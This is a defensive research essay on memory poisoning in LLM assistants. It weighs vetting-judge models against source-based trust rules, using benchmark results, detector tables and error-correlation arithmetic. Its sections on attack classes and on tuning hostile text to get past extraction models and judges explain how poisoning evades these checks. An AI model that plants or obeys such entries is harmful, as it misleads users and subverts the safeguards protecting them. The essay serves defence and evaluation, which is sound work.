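The case against the judge is that it often can't stop attacks that the extraction model lets through. If it could, it might be worth running even though it discards one good memory in seven. But both are language models that estimate how plausible and relevant a text is. If a planted statement reads like an ordinary company policy, its wording gives neither model a reason to exclude it.

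### A false sentence can look exactly like a true one

*Utility Under Attack* illustrates the problem with a user who has 20 Spotify playlists and a planted memory that the user has 15. The memory contains no instruction or odd wording, and only the number is wrong. To reject it, a judge would have to know how many playlists the user has, and an assistant that already knew this would not need the memory.

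The author tested the argument on 120 questions from LongMemEval. For each question, a model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that asserted it, in a single pass and without optimizing the wording. These 360 false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the store and lowered accuracy from 85 to 30 per cent. The software screened every write in four stages, ending with a language-model classifier, and refused none of the 360.

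The screen caught 83 per cent of the attacks in InjecAgent, a standard collection of hidden instructions, so it was not weak in general. But the author also builds the software under test, and its classifier looks for injected instructions and was not asked whether the user really had 15 playlists. The result is therefore better evidence about detectors of hostile commands than about a judge asked a different question. The underlying argument applies more broadly, to any judge that has only the text to go on.

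### MPBench: 3,240 attempts to write to memory

The most systematic evidence comes from MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark of 3,240 attack cases in six classes and 2,997 harmless cases.

| Attack class | What the hostile text does | Signal | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to store something | Strong | 600 |
| Conditional command | Arranges for a save when the user gives an everyday reply | Strong | 600 |
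| Repetition | Makes the same claim in several places, so that a summary will keep it | Strong | 600 |
| Policy-conformant fact | States a falsehood that fits the agent's idea of what is worth saving | Weak | 600 |
| False precedent | Describes an invented past task that includes the attacker's step | Weak | 600 |
| Skill procedure | Gets the agent to turn a task, including the attacker's step, into a reusable procedure | Weak | 240 |

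Rehberger's technique against Gemini was the conditional command. The policy-conformant fact is the class closest to the playlist example. In one published example, a network document presents entering a password at an outside address as standard procedure. Real network documents contain many sentences of that kind.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, Hermes and the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. In each test, the agent receives a task such as handling an email, reading a file or browsing the web, and the material it processes contains the hostile text. After the session, a separate model checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's content or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then ask the agent a related question in a new session to see whether it acts on the entry.

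| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on, if stored | Hermes: stored | Hermes: acted on, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
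| Skill procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Because the model was the same, the gap between 34 and 67 per cent must come from the software and prompts around it. Dash and colleagues attribute it mainly to how freely each agent writes to memory. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it starts condensing its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit hostile text can help it reach. This explanation is an inference, because they did not run OpenClaw with Hermes's policy. The best support for it comes from the policy-conformant facts, since whether these are kept depends only on the agent's policy. Hermes stored 65 per cent of them and OpenClaw 8 per cent.

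The agents also differ in how they use stored memories. Hermes copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool to retrieve its memories. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an agent both stores a planted fact and later acts on it, which is about 27 per cent for Hermes and 0.5 per cent for OpenClaw. OpenClaw's rate was this low without a vetting judge, which is a good argument for narrow write rules, although MPBench doesn't measure how many useful facts OpenClaw failed to save.

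On Hermes, explicit commands had the lowest write success of the six attack classes, and OpenClaw stored false precedents more often than explicit commands. A defence that recognizes only commands would therefore miss some of the most successful attacks.

In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, the researchers put the hostile text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent in ordinary use may get no such warning, so the real rates for these cases could be higher.

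### Four detectors against the same attacks

Dash and colleagues then tried four published defences against prompt injection on MPBench. PIGuard and CommandSans use small classifiers, and DataFilter uses a model with 8 billion parameters. PromptArmor asks a general-purpose model to find and remove injected instructions, and this test used Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers also retrained or adapted three of the four for memory poisoning.

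| Detector | All attacks caught | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
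| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor had the best balance, but it missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Adapting it made it slightly worse overall and left its weak-signal result unchanged. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and doesn't come from the choice of model or training data.

A test with one guard model can't support a conclusion that broad. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same method missed fewer than 1 per cent of attacks, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of clean texts, when the guard was GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or o4-mini. With the older GPT-3.5, it missed 16 per cent and raised false alarms on 11 per cent. These results show that the choice of guard model matters, but they don't measure performance on weak-signal attacks, because every attack in the benchmark used,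 AgentDojo, gives the agent explicit orders. Llama 3.1 70B had also generated MPBench's test cases, which may have made it more likely to treat the attacks as ordinary when it served as the guard.

All of these detectors screened incoming text before the agent processed it, and none examined a candidate memory, so MPBench is only indirect evidence about vetting judges. A candidate is shorter than the email or page it came from, and the extraction model may have removed the command that a detector would have recognized. But a judge assesses a single statement instead of a long document, and it can check whether that statement belongs in memory.

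### Judges tested more directly

More direct tests have produced conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that a small judge cut successful attacks by more than two thirds, and AM-Sentry's checklist stopped most poisoned emails on three of four models. But in *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) found that a judge had almost no effect. They measured how often poisoned memory changed a decision that the agent otherwise got right. For an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average rate across five kinds of attack was 58.8 per cent without a defence and 57.5 per cent with a language-model judge.

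In three of the five kinds of attack, every record that goes into memory is genuine. The attacker changes the context that shows where a lesson applies, the choice of which records to keep, or the order in which the agent combines them. Suppose several true records, all from test machines, show that skipping a backup caused no trouble, and the agent then skips the backup on a live machine. A judge that looks for false or hostile statements would find none. However, the judge also barely helped when the attacker wrote directly to memory, as the attack's success rate fell only from 31.7 to 30.7 per cent. Pan and colleagues designed these attacks to isolate each step of memory formation, and they do not claim that an outsider could easily carry them out.

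*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) examined whether a judge only needed a better threshold. The judge scored each memory from 0 to 100 for how malicious it seemed, and the software blocked memories that scored above the threshold. The attacks used "laundered" memories, Louck's term for memories that had lost the visible signs of their origin, for instance because the agent had summarized a web page in its own words.

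| Blocking threshold | Attacks that failed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | All |
| 5 | 96% | 67% |
| 20 | 81% | 15% |
| 50 | 78% | 11% |
| 75 | 74% | None |
| 100 | 44% | None |

No setting was both safe and useful. A threshold low enough to stop nearly all attacks also blocked two thirds of the legitimate actions. The test had only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases, so the percentages are rough, but the trade-off is large.

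Another of Louck's experiments counts against the view that the second model merely repeats the first one's check. In it, each of eight models served as both the agent and its own judge. On average, adding the judge reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.2 to 10.6 per cent, though with GPT-5 chat the judge flagged nothing. With Claude Opus 4.1, the undefended agent carried out 43 per cent of the blatant attacks and 36 per cent of the disguised ones. With the judge, it carried out none and was no less useful. The same model therefore flagged, as a judge, attacks that it had carried out as an agent. This shows that a second question to the same model can get a different answer, but not that a judge would catch what an extraction model misses, because the experiment compared judging a memory with acting on one.

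### Ten poisoned memories among 10,000

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly reject good memories if attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant produces 10,000 candidate memories, ten of them poisoned, and a judge performs on candidates as well as PromptArmor did on incoming text:

Poisoned memories rejected: 10 × 0.6767 ≈ 7

Good memories rejected: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About one rejection in 16 would be correct, and three of the ten poisoned memories would still get into the store. If all ten were weak-signal attacks, the judge would catch about four. A much larger share of rejections would be correct if attacks were common. With 1,000 poisoned candidates in 10,000, the judge would reject about 677 of them and 90 good ones. More than half of MPBench's cases are attacks, so its results can make a detector look more practical than it would be for a private user.

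The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Each of the seven rates that Dash and colleagues publish corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 300. If they tested on 300 harmless texts, 1 per cent means three false alarms, and the true rate could be between about 0.2 and 3 per cent. In the example, that would mean losing between 20 and 290 good memories.

Bhowmik's measurements on ordinary conversations fall within this range. The screen that blocked three of 750 messages would block 40 in 10,000. A second defence checked memories when the agent retrieved them, using only the short extracted text, without the question or the original message. It dropped 2.2 per cent, or 220 in 10,000. An audit of 50 of those drops found that the content justified only two. Because this defence checked a memory again each time the agent retrieved it, it withheld at least one memory from 15 per cent of questions.

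Stopping seven attempts to redirect contracts or steal passwords may be worth losing 100 notes about restaurants, but the developer can't assume that the good memories a judge rejects will be that trivial. Asking the user to review the rejections would save some good memories, though few people would keep reading a list in which 15 out of 16 warnings were false.

### Deciding by source instead of content

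People who doubt the judge would rather have the software decide based on where a statement came from. Dash and colleagues recommend setting narrow rules about what an agent may store, recording where each entry came from, and preventing the agent from treating outside text as the user's own words when it decides what to write to memory. Other researchers also recommend that the agent ask the user to confirm before it acts on anything an outsider supplied.

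The software that delivers the text has to record where it came from, because a language model can lose that information. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had several models condense outside text into memories. In tests based on AgentDojo, 96 to 100 per cent of attacks produced a memory that presented the attacker's content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. This left little for a content filter to detect. On one set of attacks, the filter reduced the success rate from 93 to 20 per cent but also blocked half of the legitimate actions. On another set, with more indirect wording, it stopped none of the attacks.

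Trusting a memory because of how it is worded has a similar weakness. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that an injected statement could earn a high trust score by sounding confident. It proposes giving each memory the lower of two scores, one for its content and one for its source, so that good writing can never raise a memory's score above its source's score.

Xu and colleagues go further and use a rule that needs no model. The software gives every memory one of six levels, from least to most trusted: unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. If a statement draws on several sources, it gets the level of the least trusted one. Before the agent uses a tool, the software checks whether that level meets the minimum for that type of action.

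| Action | Minimum level of the memory behind it |
|---|---|
| Read or look something up | External |
| Navigate to a page or another part of an application | User history |
| Send or change something | User-confirmed |
| Buy something | User-confirmed |
| Change a password or other credential | User-confirmed |

AM-Sentry's four-score formula could let through an outsider's email that gives a false change of address for a colleague. Under this rule, the mail software marks the email as external, and the memory keeps that mark however the extraction model rewords it. When the user later asks the agent to send the colleague a contract, the software stops and asks the user to confirm the address, because sending requires a user-confirmed memory. It would ask the same question about a genuine change of address, since the rule cannot distinguish a genuine change from a false one and leaves the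 user to find out.

No unauthorized high-risk action got past this rule in Xu and colleagues' tests. If the labels are correct, the rule's design nearly guarantees that result, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies the rule as intended. How often the rule interrupts legitimate work is more informative.

Louck measured part of this drawback with a similar system. The system lets the agent act on outside information if the user authorizes the specific action or if two independent trusted sources support it, such as a company's own registry and a confirmation from the bank. Repeated claims from outsiders don't count. With this provision, the agent was as useful as one with no defence, at 96 per cent. Without it, usefulness fell to 77 per cent. The check takes about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for a call to a judge.

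Source rules of this kind have a large gap because they control actions but not answers. The false number of playlists, the example that best shows the limits of a judge, would pass because an external memory is enough for the agent to answer a question. Louck acknowledges that false memories still bias answers under this system.

A correct label doesn't prove that an entry is true, either. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a cryptographic signature can show which component wrote an entry, but a hijacked plugin with write permission will also put valid signatures on false entries. The pre-filled links that Microsoft found would also get a trusted label.

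### What source rules lose

One objection is that much of what people want an assistant to remember comes from outside sources. Flight times, deadlines and new addresses arrive by email, and a rule that distrusts emails will lose them. This drawback is easy to overlook in testing. One of Bhowmik's defences, which blocked every message that did not come from the user, appeared to have no drawback because the test conversations had no source labels. The software treated every message as the user's, so the rule blocked nothing.

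*Utility Under Attack* shows how severe the loss can be when the software uses source to rank memories for retrieval. In simplified form, each memory's score is

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust

where trust is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one only if its advantage in similarity is greater than 0.7 × b / a. With the product's original settings, a = 0.60 and b = 0.15, so the necessary advantage was 0.175. The planted memories had an advantage of 0.32 because their wording followed the questions, and the defence had no measurable effect.

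The author then changed the settings to a = 0.45 and b = 0.35, which raised the necessary advantage to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose from 30 to 47.5 per cent. But when the author removed the attack and marked the memories containing the correct answers as untrusted, the search no longer returned any of them, and accuracy fell from 86 to 4 per cent. This was a deliberate worst case. The author estimates that an assistant that gets a tenth of its useful evidence from untrusted sources would lose about a tenth of its answers. The author suggests reserving a limited share of the retrieved memories for untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, but has not tested this.

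Another solution is to store outside claims without treating them as facts. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a system that saves each claim in a document as a record of what the document said. If an email announced a new address, the assistant would remember that the email said so, rather than simply replacing the old address. The software bases each record's permitted uses on the channel it arrived on and the user's own words. Attackers got their content stored in 38 per cent of cases with GPT-5.6-terra and 58 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, but the end-to-end success rates were only 2.6 and 6.2 per cent. Ordinary recall was better with the defence than without it.

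The system was also tested on 249 genuine requests to remember something, each paired with an attack. It gave the requested claim a higher status in 90 to 94 per cent of cases and never did so for the attacker's claim. The write success rate is a poor measure of safety for a design like this, which allows false claims to be stored but limits what they can do.

The MPBench researchers, Dash and colleagues, support a second check. They list the lack of validation between deciding to write an entry and storing it as one of the weaknesses that make attacks possible. They argue that a planted policy may look legitimate in an email and be detectable only when compared with what the agent is permitted to store and do. They want a monitor to compare memories with those permissions, including which actions the agent may take and which addresses it may contact. Ordinary software can check an address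 against a list, but recognizing that a polite sentence about login procedures would in practice turn off a security check requires something that can read, probably another language model.

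## Whether the two models make the same mistakes

A vetting judge helps only when it rejects something the extraction model let through. Most tests count how many attacks from a fixed collection a judge or detector catches, but not how many of those attacks would have reached the judge in ordinary use.

### What a second check is worth

An attacker's entry gets into the memory store only if both models pass it, so the write success rate is

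P(stored) = P(extraction model passes it) × P(judge passes it, given that the extraction model did)

If the two models tend to make mistakes on the same texts, the second factor is higher than the judge's overall error rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two checks with correlated errors. For memory, let e be the share of all attacks that the extraction model passes, and j the share that the judge would pass if it saw all of them. Then

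P(stored) = e × j + ρ × √(e × (1 − e) × j × (1 − j))

The correlation ρ is 0 if a mistake by one model gives no information about whether the other makes one too. It rises as their mistakes coincide more often.

Suppose the extraction model passes 50 per cent of all attacks and the judge would pass 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, the system stores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 per cent of attacks. A correlation of 0.5 adds about 0.11, so the system stores 26 per cent. The rate can't exceed 30 per cent, because the judge passes no more than that. It reaches 30 per cent at a correlation of about 0.65, the highest possible for two models with these pass rates.

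For 100 attacks, a correlation of 0.5 gives roughly these counts:

| | Judge would pass | Judge would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction model passes | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Extraction model drops | 4 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A developer who tested the judge on all 100 attacks would find that it rejects 70. But the extraction model already drops 46 of those 70. In use, the judge receives only the 50 attacks that the extraction model lets through, and it rejects 24 of them, so its rejection rate is 48 per cent rather than 70.

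The judge still cuts the write success rate from 50 to 26 per cent. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlation reduces the value of a second check but doesn't eliminate it. The benefit disappears only if the judge passes everything the extraction model passed.

Repeated attempts reduce the benefit further. If the two models' errors are independent, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and an attacker needs about seven attempts on average to succeed. At a correlation of 0.5, the figures are 95 per cent and about four attempts. Without a judge, they are 99.9 per cent and about two. A judge therefore mainly delays a persistent attacker, and the delay is more useful if the software also reports repeated rejections from the same sender.

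How far a test overstates the judge's value depends on how many attacks the extraction model stops. GhostWriter's business emails got past extraction about 98 per cent of the time, so a judge would see nearly all of them, and the judge's overall catch rate would hardly change. Shared mistakes matter more when the extraction model is a good filter, because the remaining attacks are then less typical. If the extraction model mostly drops visible commands, for example, the judge will mostly see plausible facts, which the detectors tested on MPBench caught less than half the time.

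A developer can measure what a judge adds without knowing how strongly the two models' mistakes correlate, by planting some attacks, letting the extraction model process them, and counting how many of the surviving candidates the judge rejects. Torres and colleagues measured GhostWriter's write success with both steps in place, so the 15 per cent they report for their checklist already includes the effect of any shared mistakes. The catch rates on MPBench, however, include attacks that the agent would never have stored.

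The correlation is also hard to measure in a memory system. The formula assumes that both models judge the same text, but the extraction model rewrites what it keeps, and an attack it drops never becomes a candidate memory. Evidence on shared mistakes therefore has to come mainly from other tasks, where several models judge the same material.

### How often language models fail together

The closest comparison is with checks on an agent's proposed actions. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave four language-model judges and a set of 174 fixed text rules the same 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which should be blocked. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1 per cent of the dangerous actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2 per cent did. Each judge therefore missed about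 half of what the other missed. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.43.

By contrast, the tests detected no correlation between the fixed rules' mistakes and those of one of the Claude judges, though Yang notes that this does not prove independence. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent of the dangerous actions. Combined with the judge, they missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent that independence predicts. The rules did poorly on subjects they were not written to cover, missing 53 per cent in a separate set of cases about cloud services and similar systems. A memory filter based on suspicious phrases might likewise make many mistakes, even if they differ from the extraction model's.

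A check can become more accurate on its own without improving a combination of checks. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's miss rate from 13.4 to 10.0 per cent. But when Yang combined the improved rules with any three of the judges, the combination caught nothing new, because every additional action the rules caught was already stopped by at least one of those judges.

Models also tend to make mistakes on the same items in tasks unrelated to security. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Kohli estimates that the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

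Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a stronger correlation between the errors of the most capable models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which the correct choice is known. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a second collection, about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

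*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and much larger study, examined over 350 models and measured how often two of them chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. This differs from the ρ in the formula because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong, but it does suggest that they share particular misconceptions. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

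Two models can fail on the same attacks without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all attacks are obvious commands and half are plausible facts, and each model lets through 10 per cent of the commands and 90 per cent of the facts. Within each group, the two models' errors are independent. Each model then lets through half of all attacks, and 41 per cent get past both, whereas multiplying the models' overall rates would give 25 per cent. The correlation between their errors across all attacks is 0.64, and replacing either model with an equally good one from another company would not reduce it.

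It is unclear how much of the measured correlation comes from difficulty. Yang attributes between 32 and 62 per cent of the excess shared misses to it, depending on the method. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each item, and on the main dataset this explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall. The definitions may explain much of the difference, because Yang counts a case as difficult if other automated checks also got it wrong, and such a case may be easy for a person. If so, a user could catch some entries that two models miss, such as a wrong count of her own playlists.

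The published correlations are probably too optimistic for false facts of this kind, because these facts cannot be checked against the text or general knowledge, which were enough to answer most of the questions in these studies.

### Changing the developer, the size or the question

The evidence is mixed on whether using another company's model as the judge helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In the example with pass rates of 50 and 30 per cent, this difference would lower the write success rate from about 27 to 23 per cent. Hossain and colleagues found no such benefit among leading models on RewardBench, where the correlation was 0.40 between Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies. When Yang added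 a judge from a third company, it also correlated with the existing judges about as closely as judges from a single company did with one another.

Kim and colleagues adjusted for developer, design and size and still found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Having the same developer raised agreement by only two percentage points on one set of questions and seven on the other.

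Pairing a large model with a much smaller one produced the lowest correlation between language models in these studies. Hossain and colleagues paired leading models with open models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and measured a correlation of 0.07. However, the small models were wrong on 34 per cent of the RewardBench items and the leading ones on 11 per cent. Using these averages, the formula predicts that two leading models from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3 per cent of items, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8 per cent, so the lower correlation only slightly outweighs the small model's higher error rate. A vetting judge that was wrong a third of the time would also reject many honest memories.

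| Study | What the models judged | Models compared | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | How two sentences are related | Nine models, seven families | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | Labels for online shops | Same family | 0.53 |
| *SynthAVE* | Labels for online shops | Different families | 0.34 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The better of two answers | Leading models, same company | 0.40 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The better of two answers | Leading models, different companies | 0.42 |
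| Hossain and colleagues | The better of two answers | A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 |
| Yang | Whether to block an agent's action | Two language models | 0.34 or 0.43 (median) |
| Yang | Whether to block an agent's action | A language model and fixed rules | About 0 (median) |

Yang's median for two language models is higher when actions passed to a human for review are counted as misses rather than catches.

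Asking the judge a different question may help more than choosing a judge from a different developer, so a team with limited time should probably try that first. Rewording the same question doesn't seem to do much. Hossain and colleagues found that two styles of prompt made no difference to the correlation on RewardBench, and Kohli got similar results with three versions of a prompt. But all of these prompts asked for the same decision. A team can instead ask the judge what could go wrong if the assistant acted on an entry. This is probably part of why AM-Sentry's checklist did so much better than its question about usefulness.

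Results from panels of models also need careful interpretation, because a panel decides by vote, while a vetting judge can veto a memory on its own. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A majority can outvote a lone correct model, but with a veto that model is enough to stop an attack, so correlated errors do less damage than the voting results suggest. However, a single mistaken model can also block a legitimate memory, so a developer can't simply keep adding judges.

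### Text tuned to the memory system

The correlations come from fixed collections of cases, but an attacker can rewrite a text that fails. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed at Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, tests how much such rewriting helps. It has 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack, each spread over several sessions. In each run, the researchers added one hostile instruction to a single tool result, such as a document the agent had opened. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks, and the researchers checked whether in later sessions the agent did what the attacker wanted.

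Yang and colleagues compared five memory systems (A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora). After the session with the hostile text, a language model inspected the memory and classified what it found as exact, transformed or fragmented copies. An exact copy kept the whole instruction word for word, a transformed copy kept its meaning in other words, and a fragmented copy kept only part of the meaning. They publish only the combined share of all three types, so readers can't tell how often each system kept a complete instruction.

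Another language model produced the tuned version by revising the text over several rounds on separate practice tasks. It used a description of the memory system and feedback on how well each version worked. The figures below are for sequences in a single subject area, and GPT-5.6 Luna ran both the agent and its memory.

| Memory system | Stored: ordinary text | Stored: tuned text | Later tasks affected: ordinary text | Later tasks affected: tuned text |
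|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 97.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 95.7% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 77.4% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 98.9% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Tuning increased the share of affected later tasks by 2 to 31 percentage points. Four of the systems, A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta and Memora, keep some record of the session as well as anything they extract from it. They already stored almost everything, so the increase had little to do with getting past a filter. The tuned text mainly made the agent more likely to obey an entry once the software had retrieved it. With Letta, for example, the agent acted on 24 per cent of retrievals before tuning and 64 per cent afterwards.

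Mem0 stores only extracted facts, so its results are the most informative about an extraction model. The configuration appears to use Mem0's newer method, which only adds facts, whereas Wang and colleagues tested the older one. Mem0 kept out the ordinary text in 39 per cent of runs, but tuning cut that share by more than two fifths. Tuning also raised the share of runs in which the attacker affected at least one later task from 15 to 40 per cent. Extraction therefore hindered the attack, but an attacker who could practise overcame much of that obstacle.

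The extraction model stored hostile text less often when the tasks were more varied, possibly because the instruction often had nothing to do with the task in which it arrived. In sequences that mixed all four subject areas, Mem0 stored the text in 49 per cent of runs. When the memory already held entries from about 50 earlier conversations, Mem0 stored the text about as often, at 48 per cent, but the share of later tasks affected fell from 6.4 to 2.6 per cent because the poisoned entries had to compete with more entries in the search.

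Yang and colleagues also tested the text they had tuned on Luna with three other models. Mem0 stored it in 71 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4-mini, 91 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 94 per cent with GLM-5.3-Flash, so the attacker didn't need to practise on the exact model a developer used. Without results for ordinary text, it is hard to say how much the tuning contributed, because those models may save more text in general.

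These experiments all tested extraction and the later use of memories, not vetting judges. Yang and colleagues leave defences to future work. Their results contain one hint that the same model can treat a text differently in different roles. With the tuned text and Mem0, Luna carried out the instruction immediately in only 10 per cent of runs, but its memory stored the text in 77 per cent. Louck's finding that a model could flag attacks it had carried out as an agent is another such hint. However, an instruction may have stayed in memory unused because nothing in the first task called for it, and in that case the low figure doesn't mean that Luna recognized an attack.

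### When the attacker adjusts to both models

With Mem0's figures, a judge that would pass 30 per cent of all attacks should reduce write success to 18 per cent for the ordinary text and 23 per cent for the tuned text, if its errors were independent of the extraction model's. The upper limit is 30 per cent for both. These figures assume that the tuning has no effect on the judge, but an attacker has every reason to tune the text against the judge as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that defences that did well against fixed attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them.

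The measured correlations offer little assurance against such an attacker, because they describe how often two checks fail together across a collection of cases, and the attacker needs only one text that gets past both. For this reason, Yang, whose tests of action checks included no adaptive attacker, warns against relying even on the combination of rules and a judge, whose errors are nearly independent.

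A second check still makes the attacker's search harder. The text now has to seem worth remembering to one model and harmless to the other, and it also has to change what the assistant does later. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that texts that pass all of a system's checks at once can be much rarer than separate tests of each check suggest. The judge may reject a visible command, and a version mild enough to pass may have no effect when the assistant retrieves it. An attack like the false change of address avoids this problem because it needs no command.

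An attack is also more likely to work if the attacker can practise. Anyone can install Mem0's open-source package and try out texts on it, but a developer can keep its own judge prompt private. The attacker can still practise on a substitute judge built from a widely available model and a guess at the prompt. A text tuned on the substitute is more likely to work against the real judge if the two make similar mistakes. A developer can make practice less useful by not telling senders whether the assistant saved their message. This is easier for a private email assistant than for a shared one, where the attacker can ask the assistant what it remembers.

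## Whether the judge sees anything the extraction model did not

Two models that tend to misjudge the same sentences can still reach different verdicts if one has better evidence, but a vetting judge often has worse evidence than the extraction model. The extraction model reads the conversation, including the email or web page the attacker wrote, while the judge may get only the sentence the extraction model produced. Everything in that sentence was already available to the extraction model, so a judge that works from it alone can do better only by being a better model or answering a better question.

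### What extraction removes

Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. Suppose the email comes from a supplier, is mostly about a late delivery, and ends by asking the assistant to keep the preference in mind. The extraction model may save "User prefers to forward outgoing invoices to", followed by the address. That memory leaves out the request to the assistant, the supplier's name, and the fact that the claim came from a message about a delivery, so it reads like something the user said.

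The attacker doesn't have to cause this rewording, because extraction prompts call for short facts about the user that make sense on their own. Dash and colleagues add that a model can't reliably identify a statement's source once several sources share its context window, and that summarization prompts typically don't include an instruction to keep trusted and untrusted text apart.

Xu and colleagues ran a detector of injected instructions on memories that a model had already condensed. On all five test sets in their main comparison, the attack succeeded exactly as often with the detector as without it, with success rates ranging from 49 to 100 per cent. They did not run the detector on the original text, so it may simply have been weak.

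Source labels can help a judge find poisoned memories that read like honest ones. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 candidate memories that read like ordinary user preferences. Ten are poisoned, and all ten are among the 50 that came from emails or web pages. If the poisoned and honest sentences look alike, a judge that has only the text must treat each candidate as having a 1 per cent chance of being poisoned, and it has no reason to reject any. With correct source labels, it can narrow the search to the 50, of which 20 per cent are poisoned. Rejecting all 50 would still discard four honest memories for every poisoned one, so the judge would need more evidence to choose among them.

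### Four inputs for the same entry

A developer can give the judge more than the bare sentence, or less. The table applies four designs to the invoice entry.

| What the judge receives | What it can detect | What it still can't tell | Attacker's text in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate alone | Invoices would go to an outside address | Whether the user ever asked for this | The claim, reworded |
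| Candidate and a source label set by software | A supposed user preference came from an email | Whether the email is honest | The claim, reworded |
| Candidate and the original passage | The command, the unrelated subject, and the change from a supplier's claim to a user's preference | Whether a claim that looks normal in the passage is true | The whole passage |
| Scores and metadata only | A first judge scored the source as the user, but the record names an outside sender | Any mistake that leaves the scores consistent with the record | None, unless the metadata includes text the sender chose |

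A judge that considers consequences may need only the candidate memory, because sending invoices to an outside address is risky whoever suggested it. But a user whose accountant works at another firm might give the same instruction as an attacker, and a judge that sees only the candidate has to treat the two the same way, accepting or rejecting both.

A source label of a few words separates these two cases, and the attacker doesn't write it. It can't help if the accountant makes the request by email, as a real accountant might. It also fails when hostile text arrives as the user's own message, as it does with pre-filled links.

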